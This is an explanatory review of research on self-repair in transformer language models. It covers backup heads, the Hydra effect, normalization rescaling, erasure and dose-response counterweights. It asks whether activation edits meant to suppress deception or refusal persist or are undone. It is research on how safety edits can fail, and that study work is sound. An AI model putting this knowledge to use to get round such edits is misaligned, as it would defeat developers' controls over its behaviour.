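# Whether neural networks compensate for activation edits that suppress unwanted behavior

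## Activation edits and what counts as compensation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. While it runs, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, from the input. These are distinct from its weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. An activation edit is a change made to the activations during the run, by deleting part of them or adding something to them. Researchers first used these edits to find out which parts of a network do what. They now also use them to control behavior, for example to make a model less likely to lie. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey work on the internals of neural networks and list this kind of control, called steering, among the ways that understanding a model could make it safer.

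An activation edit needs no retraining and can target one behavior, but the rest of the network may compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted single layers of a language model and found that later layers made up for much of the loss. If the same happens when a developer suppresses deception, the suppression may be weaker than it looks or may not last. Whether it happens depends a good deal on what counts as compensation, and making that precise requires some technical definitions.

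### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it starts by looking up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in the text. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out some normalization steps:

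x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In these equations, components only add to the stream, so a later component can cancel an earlier one only by adding the opposite of what the earlier one added.

The attention part of a layer consists of several parallel heads. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number that function outputs is the activation of one neuron. So only heads move information between positions. For a model to continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", some head has to bring information about the Colosseum to the last word, because the prediction comes from the vector at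 that position.

After the last layer, a final normalization divides that vector by a measure of its size (in many models, the square root of the average squared entry). A last matrix turns the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is the whole computation from input to logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs another forward pass.

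Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the components, as long as the divisor in the final normalization stays the same. But an edit that shrinks the vector also shrinks the divisor, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this rescaling alone can offset some of a deletion's effect.

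### Deleting, replacing and adding

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else. Write z(u) for the output on the current input u, and z̃ for the replacement. The common choices are:

- zero ablation, z̃ = 0
- mean ablation, z̃ = the average of z(u′) over a set of inputs u′
- resample ablation, z̃ = z(u′) for one other input u′, usually repeated with many different inputs so that the experimenter can average the effects

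The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a component's output may never be near zero in normal use, so some of the damage from zeroing it can come from the unusual value. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal activity, but they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example about the Colosseum in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" replace the landmark but keep the information that the sentence is English and about a place. Activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum do roughly the reverse. A report of an ablated head therefore needs to specify what replaced the head's output.

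Steering adds a direction. If h is the residual stream at some layer,

h becomes h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A usual recipe for v, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze in detail, is to average the activations over many texts that show a behavior, average them again over texts that don't, and subtract. A negative α pushes the model away from the behavior.

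To remove a direction altogether, researchers use projection. With d a direction of length one,

h becomes h − d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is a single number, the amount of d in h, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. Steering instead moves every input by the same step, however much of the behavior was already there. For example, let d = (1, 0). Projection turns both h = (3, 4) and h = (−1, 4) into (0, 4). Steering that adds (−3, 0) also moves the first vector to (0, 4), but it moves the second to (−4, 4), well past zero along d.

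Projection can also be built into a model's weights, which matters once training is involved. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation showing that replacing each weight matrix W that feeds the residual stream with W − ddᵀW has the same effect as projecting during the run. A developer can therefore ship the model with the edit already included.

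Directions for editing also come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns a long list of features, called latents, and expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Many latents track something a person can name, such as cooking vocabulary. Researchers use latents instead of single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

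### Direct and total effect

In an example Rushing and Nanda use to explain their measurements, an attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. If nothing else had changed, the logit would have dropped by about 0.5, so later parts of the model must together have contributed about 0.3 more than before.

The 0.5 is the head's direct effect, and the drop of 0.2 is the total effect of the ablation. McGrath and colleagues define both through interventions. For the direct effect, the experimenter changes one component, holds every other component at its value from the intact run, and measures the change in the logit. For the total effect, the experimenter changes the component and lets everything downstream recompute before measuring the logit. Both calculations are exact because a program can set any number in the network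 to any value and run the same input again.

Removing a head can also disrupt later components that rely on its output, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Breakage tends to make the total effect larger than the direct effect, while compensation makes it smaller, so the gap between the two is a net figure. If removing a head breaks one later component and causes another to compensate, the two changes can cancel and leave no gap.

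### What counts as compensation

Compensation, in the strict sense, requires the edit to cause a change elsewhere in the system that restores some of what the edit removed. The return of the behavior is not enough by itself, and neither is a change elsewhere, since an edit in an early layer alters nearly everything after it.

A direct way to check both conditions together is to make the edit twice, once letting the model run freely and once holding the suspected compensators at the values they had in the intact model. If the behavior survives only in the free run, the change in those components was preserving it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, with sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". When they removed three attention heads that normally supply "Mary",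 the model's preference for the right name held up fairly well. When they also froze a set of backup heads at their original outputs, the preference fell sharply.

The definition doesn't require a dormant part to switch on. A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows why that requirement would be too narrow. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the component under study, f is a later component that depends on it, and x is normally 1. In one version, f is 0 while x is intact and rises to 1 when x is deleted, so y stays at 1. In the other, f is always −x, so f rises from −1 to 0 when x is deleted, and y stays at 0. f rises by 1 in both versions, but in the second it was cancelling x and merely stopped. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what researchers have called self-repair is really this second pattern. Whether they are right is a question about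 mechanism that the definition shouldn't settle in advance.

Two other things can look like compensation from the outside.

An edit that misses part of a mechanism can look as if it triggered compensation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which component C is active if A or B is active. If researchers ablate A, C stays active because B was already supplying the same signal. B did not change, so nothing compensated. Edits to a single direction are vulnerable to this problem. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that most steering methods assume that one direction controls the target behavior. If several directions do, the unedited ones keep working. Mean and resample ablation can also leave in place the part of a signal that doesn't vary across the chosen inputs.

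Redundancy is easy to mistake for compensation, even with careful measurements. In the A-or-B circuit, ablating B alone does nothing, but ablating it after A destroys the behavior. The effect of ablating B grows even though ablating A doesn't change B's output, so a growing ablation effect can't distinguish redundancy from compensation. The freezing test can, because holding B at its original output changes nothing when that output never changed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small did change their outputs, so that result counts as compensation in the strict sense.

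The other effect that can be mistaken for compensation occurs when an edit is strong enough to distort the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that any amount of steering raises the model's average prediction error. For small steering strengths α, the increase is proportional to α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. They also find that, as α grows, the probability of most individual tokens associated with the target concept rises to a peak and then falls, while a few extreme tokens come to dominate. They saw the same rise and fall in real models. This pattern follows from the arithmetic of adding one vector, but someone who turned up the strength and watched the intended words fade could easily conclude that the network was compensating.

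When an edit adds a vector v at a very large strength α, the final normalization shrinks almost everything except v to near zero, and the output stops depending on the prompt. A deception test at that strength is uninformative, whatever the score. Projection has no adjustable strength, but it can also ruin a model's output. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that removing a direction made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produce nonsense.

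### Three timescales

The fastest compensation, which researchers call self-repair, happens within one forward pass, with the weights unchanged. If the edit is in layer 18, only later layers can offset it. A projection that removes the direction d at every layer also removes any of it that later components add back, so any repair has to use other directions.

A slower kind of compensation can happen as the model generates text. Each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so an edit that pushes an answer off course also leaves evidence of the error in the text the model reads. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models toward irrelevant topics and found that the largest of them would occasionally write something like "wait, that's not right" and return to the question while the steering was still on.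 This doesn't require a change to the weights either, because the model is responding to new text in its input.

The slowest form of compensation is further training, which adjusts the weights and can rebuild a function in a new way. Glass and colleagues built edits into the weights of five models and then trained the models on ordinary data. The suppressed behavior often largely returned, even though the edit remained almost entirely in place.

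Only the first two timescales apply to a deployed model with frozen weights. Its weights do not adapt to the edit, however long the edit stays on, so the model cannot recover slowly as a brain can after a lesion, when the connections themselves keep changing. A system that saves notes and reads them back in a later session carries text between sessions, which extends the second timescale but does not add the third. The weights stay frozen only until someone trains the model again, which developers and their customers routinely do.

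## How later layers offset a deleted component

Most of what researchers know about self-repair comes from four studies published between 2022 and 2024. They used models that are small by current standards, so the specific numbers are outdated, but later work still uses their methods and most of their terminology. One team found the first case by accident while trying to explain something else.

### Three name movers and eight backups

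In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain, head by head, how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), two names appear, one is repeated, and the correct continuation is the name that appeared only once. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct one. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

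GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, and 26 of them are responsible for most of its performance on this task. Some early and middle heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry that information to the last word of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Two more heads, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help the model hedge its predictions.

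"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". It identifies three attention heads, called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the output. To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name belongs there but removes which name it is. The model's margin for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between their logits, fell by only 5% rather than collapsing. Eight other heads that had contributed little before the ablation were now writing "Mary" to the output, and the paper calls them backup name movers.

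Wang and colleagues picked the eight backup heads using an effect-size threshold of 2%, which they admit is arbitrary. Four of the heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two behave more unusually. After the deletion, one of the two negative name movers lowered the logit for "Mary" less than before, and the other began to raise it.

Gong and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 on their own sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, so "Mary" went from about 13 times as likely as "John" to about 10 times. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs, which distinguishes compensation from redundancy, lowered the margin by another 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, presumably because later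 components responded to the freezing.

### The Hydra effect

Compensation seen on one task in one small model could easily have been a quirk. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues looked for it in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

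McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of deleting a layer was smaller than its direct effect, though they had expected it to be at least as large. When they deleted attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they concede that the analogy is loose. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token, which they call erasure. After the deletion, these layers lowered it less.

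In the toy model y = x + f, the later component f can either cancel x all along, which is called erasure, or replace x only when x is missing. Measuring only y can't distinguish the two, because y stays the same either way when x is deleted. But replacement requires much more of the network. Erasure needs only x, while replacement requires f to detect that x is missing and to have its own access to the input that x normally copies. In a transformer, that access is often available because a later head can still attend to the earlier words.

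McGrath and colleagues measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and comparing the sum with the direct effect of the deleted layer. When they deleted a middle layer, the later changes restored about 70% of the loss. If that layer had added 1.0 to a token's logit, deleting it lowered the logit by about 0.3. Compensation was incomplete on average for every deleted layer past the 13th.

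The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the downstream response. This means the response was predictable from one prompt to the next, not that later layers restored 92% of the lost effect. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. Compensation by attention layers, which the name "Hydra" suggests, accounted for more of the response in earlier layers.

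A layer's depth also limits what this method can detect. Deleting early layers does a lot of damage, but they have almost no direct effect on the output, so later layers have little direct effect to restore. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate. The clean results come from the layers in between.

Compensation does not depend on dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as the cause because it would reward a network for having backup components, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still compensated.

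### Single heads on ordinary text

Deleting a whole layer is a drastic thing to do, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda therefore deleted one head at a time, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, on general text of the kind that models train on. For the smaller models they used a million tokens. Their measure is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal costs only 0.2 gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Had the logit gone up by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, which is more than the head had contributed. Had the logit dropped by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, a sign that the deletion broke something downstream.

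Any one head matters for only a small share of tokens, so for each head Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, which was partial on average but varied widely between tokens. Deleting the same head might remove nearly its full contribution on one token and none on another, and sometimes the model did better without it. For some heads with a large direct effect, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between that effect and the damage from deletion. They also observed informally that some basic heads, including those that copy information from the previous token, didn't seem to get repaired.

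The regularity that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 doesn't hold for single heads on ordinary text. A developer who deletes a head can expect some compensation on average, but can't predict the amount on a given prompt.

In Pythia models, many attention heads in the last layer also showed self-repair when deleted. The attention and MLP parts of each layer in these models work in parallel on the same input, so no head, neuron or layer comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalization could have offset their deletion.

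### Repair by rescaling

Let r be the final vector, S the divisor in the final normalization, and L the direction that gives the correct token's logit, so that logit = ⟨r, L⟩/S. Deleting a last-layer head changes r by some amount ΔH and changes the divisor to S′. The new logit is ⟨r + ΔH, L⟩/S′. Subtracting the old logit, and measuring the head's direct effect with the original divisor, gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

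Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

If the normalization divisor didn't change, the logit would fall by exactly the head's direct effect. But the divisor usually shrinks, because a head that strongly supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter.

Suppose, using made-up but realistic numbers, that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit is 15, and ΔDE = −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution without any change in the other components' outputs.

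This kind of repair does very little to preserve a behavior, though. The rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor (leaving aside a fixed offset in some models), so it can't change their order. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 14.7, which is 0.3 below the correct token, and the deleted head didn't affect it. After the deletion and rescaling, the correct token is at 14.79 and the rival at about 14.99, so the rival wins, as it would have without rescaling. By the formula, this is 0.29 logits of self-repair, even though the model's answer changed.

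How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the small model Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can raise the correct logit even when the head had been increasing it. With a ratio of 1.05, the illustration above gives 0.75 − 0.525, a rise of about 0.23. Rushing and Nanda advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation or to hold the divisor fixed.

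The share of self-repair that comes from rescaling is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% because a few extreme tokens would otherwise have dominated the average. They treat the figure as a rough indication, since it could also arise if rescaling offset the whole contribution on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Other experiments suggest a smaller role. Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% of the response to rescaling in a task where models judge statements true or false. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed in GPT-2 small, the ablation effects of the backup heads still grew about 80% as much as before.

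The choice of score probably explains part of the gap. Rushing and Nanda measure the logit of one token, which can be large, and rescaling multiplies the whole value. Ahmad and colleagues measure a difference between competing answers. If that difference is 4, a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.08.

### Repair by erasing less

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. If someone deletes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.0. The formula gives −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

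A backup head can produce the same logit drop and self-repair as anti-erasure. If a name mover adds 1.0 to the logit and a backup adds nothing until the name mover is deleted, then adds 0.7, the logit falls by 0.3 and self-repair is again 0.7. But the backup still supplies 0.7 of support for the name, whereas in the anti-erasure case the head and neuron together supplied 0.3 before the deletion and nothing after it. This difference matters a lot to someone trying to suppress a behavior, because backups keep the behavior going, while anti-erasure mostly means that the deleted component mattered less than its direct effect suggested.

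Attention heads can erase too, which explains the negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the stronger of the two on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers estimate that this mechanism accounts for about 77% of what the head does across general text.

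In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads suppress that prediction because the word has already appeared. When the name movers are deleted, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the repair by dividing the change in its contribution by the total change. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

Backup heads attend less to the name "Mary" when the name mover heads copy it. When the name movers are deleted, the backups attend to it more and copy it themselves. To test whether backups respond to how strongly the model already predicts "Mary", McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction that raises the name's logit from the signal the backups receive. Most backups hardly reacted, so some other part of the name movers' output, which nobody had identified at the time, must be mainly responsible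 for suppressing them. An edit aimed only at a word's output direction could therefore leave most of these backups unchanged, while deleting the whole head activates them.

In MLP layers, the compensation comes from a small number of neurons at a time. Rushing and Nanda deleted one late attention head in each of four models and examined the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The top neurons had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and they lowered it less after the deletion.

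The neurons that respond most strongly change with the prompt, which makes it hard for an engineer to find and freeze a fixed set. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer shift slightly, in directions that largely cancel. So the strongest responders don't fully account for what the layer does.

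### How much survives in larger models

The early studies measured these effects separately, on different tasks. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put them into one account for the IOI task. They delete the heads that retrieve the right name and write

H = D − R − B − N

D is the removed direct contribution. R, or release, is how much less the copy-suppressing heads now suppress the name. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. H is the remaining harm, the actual drop in the margin.

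In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, deleting the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Backup responses supplied 0.51 and release supplied 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. Release can't exceed the amount the suppressing heads were subtracting before the deletion, which was 0.41 logits in this model. When Gupta and colleagues deleted twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

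They then compared six Pythia models, which all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they tried to remove a similar amount, about 0.8 logits:

| Pythia model | Removed (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Normalization (N) | Remaining harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
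| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered everything they lost and slightly more, so their harm is negative. The two largest recovered about a third of what they lost. Most of the compensation in the 410M model came from release, while almost all of it in the 1B and 1.4B models came from backups.

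Copy-suppressing heads lower the correct name's logit by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. The larger model therefore has much less suppression to release, which explains part of the decline.

The backup column is harder to interpret because B is a net figure. In the 12B model, Gupta and colleagues froze the 34 heads that responded most helpfully, and the harm rose by about 0.30 logits, even though the attention heads' net response had been only 0.07. When they also froze the copy-suppressing heads, the harm came to 1.02, more than the 0.85 they had removed. So the large model still compensates, but other changes counteract this. Opposing responses across many heads may cancel each other, though the experiments didn't test that.

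The evidence doesn't rule out self-repair in large models. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss from deletions at middle layers, and it is about the same size as the Pythia model that restored a third. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect. The Chinchilla experiment deleted whole layers, tested facts and measured the logit of one token, while the Pythia experiment deleted selected heads, tested names and measured the margin between two logits. Gupta and colleagues used a single task with templated sentences, and their largest model has 12 billion parameters. These results don't show how a current frontier model would respond to a deletion, but it seems safe to say that the near-complete repair in GPT-2 small is not typical.

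### From the next token to a whole answer

All of these studies measured the logits at one position after a fixed prompt. None let the edited model write an answer and then checked whether a behavior had survived. Rushing and Nanda list this as one of their limitations. They measured how later components restore a head's direct effect on the next token, and they don't know whether the same mechanisms restore behavior more broadly.

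A behavior can persist without logit repair or change despite it. In the IOI task, the correct name stays ahead throughout, so always picking the most likely token would produce "Mary" with or without the name movers. In other tasks, a logit loss of 0.2 might be enough to change a word, and every later word then depends on the changed text. Lies are also harder to measure this way because they can be worded in many ways, so there is no single correct next token whose logit an experimenter could track. The claim may also be determined well before the model writes the words that state it.

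These experiments removed heads and layers, whereas a developer who wants to suppress deception would more likely remove or add a direction, perhaps at many layers at once. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also rebuild the internal features that an ablation removes, and not only the logits those features support.

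## Whether self-repair is a reaction to damage

The term "self-repair" suggests that a network detects a loss and responds to it. A deletion experiment can't show whether this is true, because it only compares the network with and without the component. A later head that contributes more after the deletion may have switched on when the component disappeared. But it may also adjust to that component in every ordinary run, in which case the deletion was just an unusually large change. Two papers from 2026 give these two descriptions. Ahmad and colleagues hold that nothing switches on, while Gong and colleagues describe backups that stay dormant until another component fails.

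Anyone suppressing a behavior can measure a standing adjustment in advance with small edits, but would be able to detect a truly dormant backup only once the full edit was in place.

### A slope instead of a switch

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge statements true or false. Each true statement ("The Colosseum is in Rome") has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted ("The Colosseum is in Paris"). The score is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, giving one or two core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement removes 53–57% of the score.

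Instead of deleting the core, the researchers turned its signal down by degrees. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ the partner's activation minus the current one. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 3 and Δ = −4. On the true statement, λ = 1 gives 5, the normal value. λ = 0 gives 3, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and λ = −1 gives 1, the value for the false statement. Zero ablation of this neuron corresponds to λ = −1.5, so it doesn't remove the signal. It pushes the neuron past the value for "false".

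Next they measured what a later unit contributes at each dose. They replaced that unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much the score fell. A positive contribution E supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. For most units, E followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

*Own* is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope of the unit's contribution against the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A unit with a positive slope, which the paper calls a relay, contributes less as the signal falls.

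The researchers chose units from the weights alone, looking for ones that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Because the units were hand-picked, that proportion probably doesn't apply to networks in general. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²) at the new doses, depending on the model.

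If a unit switched on at some threshold, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. A line fits a gradual response much better. But the test doses lie between the three fitted ones, and a gentle curve through those three points predicted the results more accurately than the line. The experiment therefore supports a smooth response more strongly than an exactly straight one. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off, and the law no longer holds.

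The steepness of the slopes can also be partly predicted from the weights. A later unit's slope tends to be steeper when the directions it reads more closely match the direction a core neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with the unit's contribution in the intact model as with the slope's steepness.

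Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of its three name movers as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where the edit can affect them. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppressing head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. Two other backups had no measurable slope. The tenth head's response was curved, but it became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppressing head, which had been absorbing most of its response.

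Differences in dose may also explain some of the variation between prompts that earlier studies found. Mean ablation typically puts the two name movers at a dose of about 0, but for one of them, 40% of the sentence pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1. Mean ablation therefore gives prompts different doses, even if the experimenter believes each received the same deletion.

Ahmad and colleagues studied verdicts at a single token position and leave open whether the account applies to generated text. They conjecture that counterweights explain why refusals partly recover after someone ablates a direction responsible for them, but they haven't tested this. They also say their results don't rule out "genuine gating", in which a unit has no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

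### Backups that look irrelevant

Such a unit is at least possible, and Gong and colleagues prove it with a small constructed model. Its output is

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is a direction in the logits, q is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 once they are removed, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does nudging it slightly. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give exactly the same measurements. Once q = 0, the bracket equals b, and the backup supplies the whole of w.

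A score can't distinguish these two components if it uses only each component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that real backups are like this.

To find backups in practice, the researchers remove the primary set first. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), gives each candidate head u the score

score(u) = effect of ablating u with the primary set removed − effect of ablating u in the intact model

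The "effect" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. Subtracting the second term prevents a head from ranking highly just because it always matters.

One test of CoAx used GPT-2 small, where earlier work had already identified eight backup name movers among the 141 candidate heads. The test measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method that uses only the intact model and 0.758 for ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction. However, only four of CoAx's top eight heads are known backups.

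A large enough disturbance might make many heads matter more, regardless of which components it affected. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.40 (standard deviation 0.13), so it did not reveal the backup heads.

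They also tested whether the heads CoAx selects preserve the behavior by removing the name movers and freezing CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. The margin for the correct name fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, though results for the random sets varied widely. Freezing the eight known backups had lowered the margin by 0.57, so CoAx may have found some compensating heads that the original list leaves out.

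The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the CoAx score matched the direction of the measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

A unit whose contribution changes steadily with the core's signal can look like a dormant backup that switches on after damage. This happens when the unit is measured only with the signal intact and with it gone. Suppose the unit contributes own + γλ, where λ is the fraction of the core's signal that remains, own = 2 and γ = −2. It contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 2 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). At λ = ½ it contributes 1, which shows that its contribution rises gradually as the signal weakens.

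The backup in the constructed model behaves in the same way. Ablating it changes the output by (1 − q)w, which is a straight line with own = 1 and γ = −1 when q is the dose. The constructed model proves that a backup can be undetectable in the intact model, yet its backup also follows the dose law. These results are compatible because the slope is a relation between two components, and measuring one component in an otherwise intact model doesn't reveal it.

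At least one real neuron comes close to this pattern. For a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral that promotes words like "incorrect" and "wrong", Ahmad and colleagues estimate own at 0.095 and the slope at −0.093. Its contribution is therefore almost zero in the intact model and tiny but positive once the core signal is neutral.

"Counterweight" covers both backups and erasers, which are units that only erase less after a deletion. For example, a unit with own = 0 and γ = −2 is an eraser because it contributes −2 in the intact model and 0 after the deletion. The slope γ determines how much a unit's contribution changes, while own determines whether the unit supports the behavior after the signal is gone.

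In the paper's four main examples of counterweights, *own* is negative. The Qwen counterweight contributes about −2.9 in the intact model and still about −1.8 on the fitted line at λ = 0. It starts to support the verdict only when the core carries an exaggerated version of the opposite signal. For these units, removing the signal reduces their opposition to the verdict but doesn't make them replace the signal.

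The backup name movers, by contrast, together already supported the correct name before the deletion, and did so about three times as strongly afterward. Experimenters can also identify them in the intact model by comparing pairs of heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers across prompts, and reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. The proof doesn't cover this kind of measurement because it concerns scores for one component at a time.

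To determine whether real backup heads respond gradually or switch on at a threshold, researchers would have to weaken the name mover heads gradually and measure each backup head on each prompt. Two partial versions of this experiment favor a gradual response. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads responded more as more of the primary heads were removed, and Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the later backup heads they tested changed smoothly with the dose. But both results are averages over many prompts, and an average would also rise smoothly if a head switched on at a different threshold for each prompt. A single prompt on which a backup head's response stayed flat through small doses and then jumped would be good evidence of a threshold.

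### What the new results mean for rescaling

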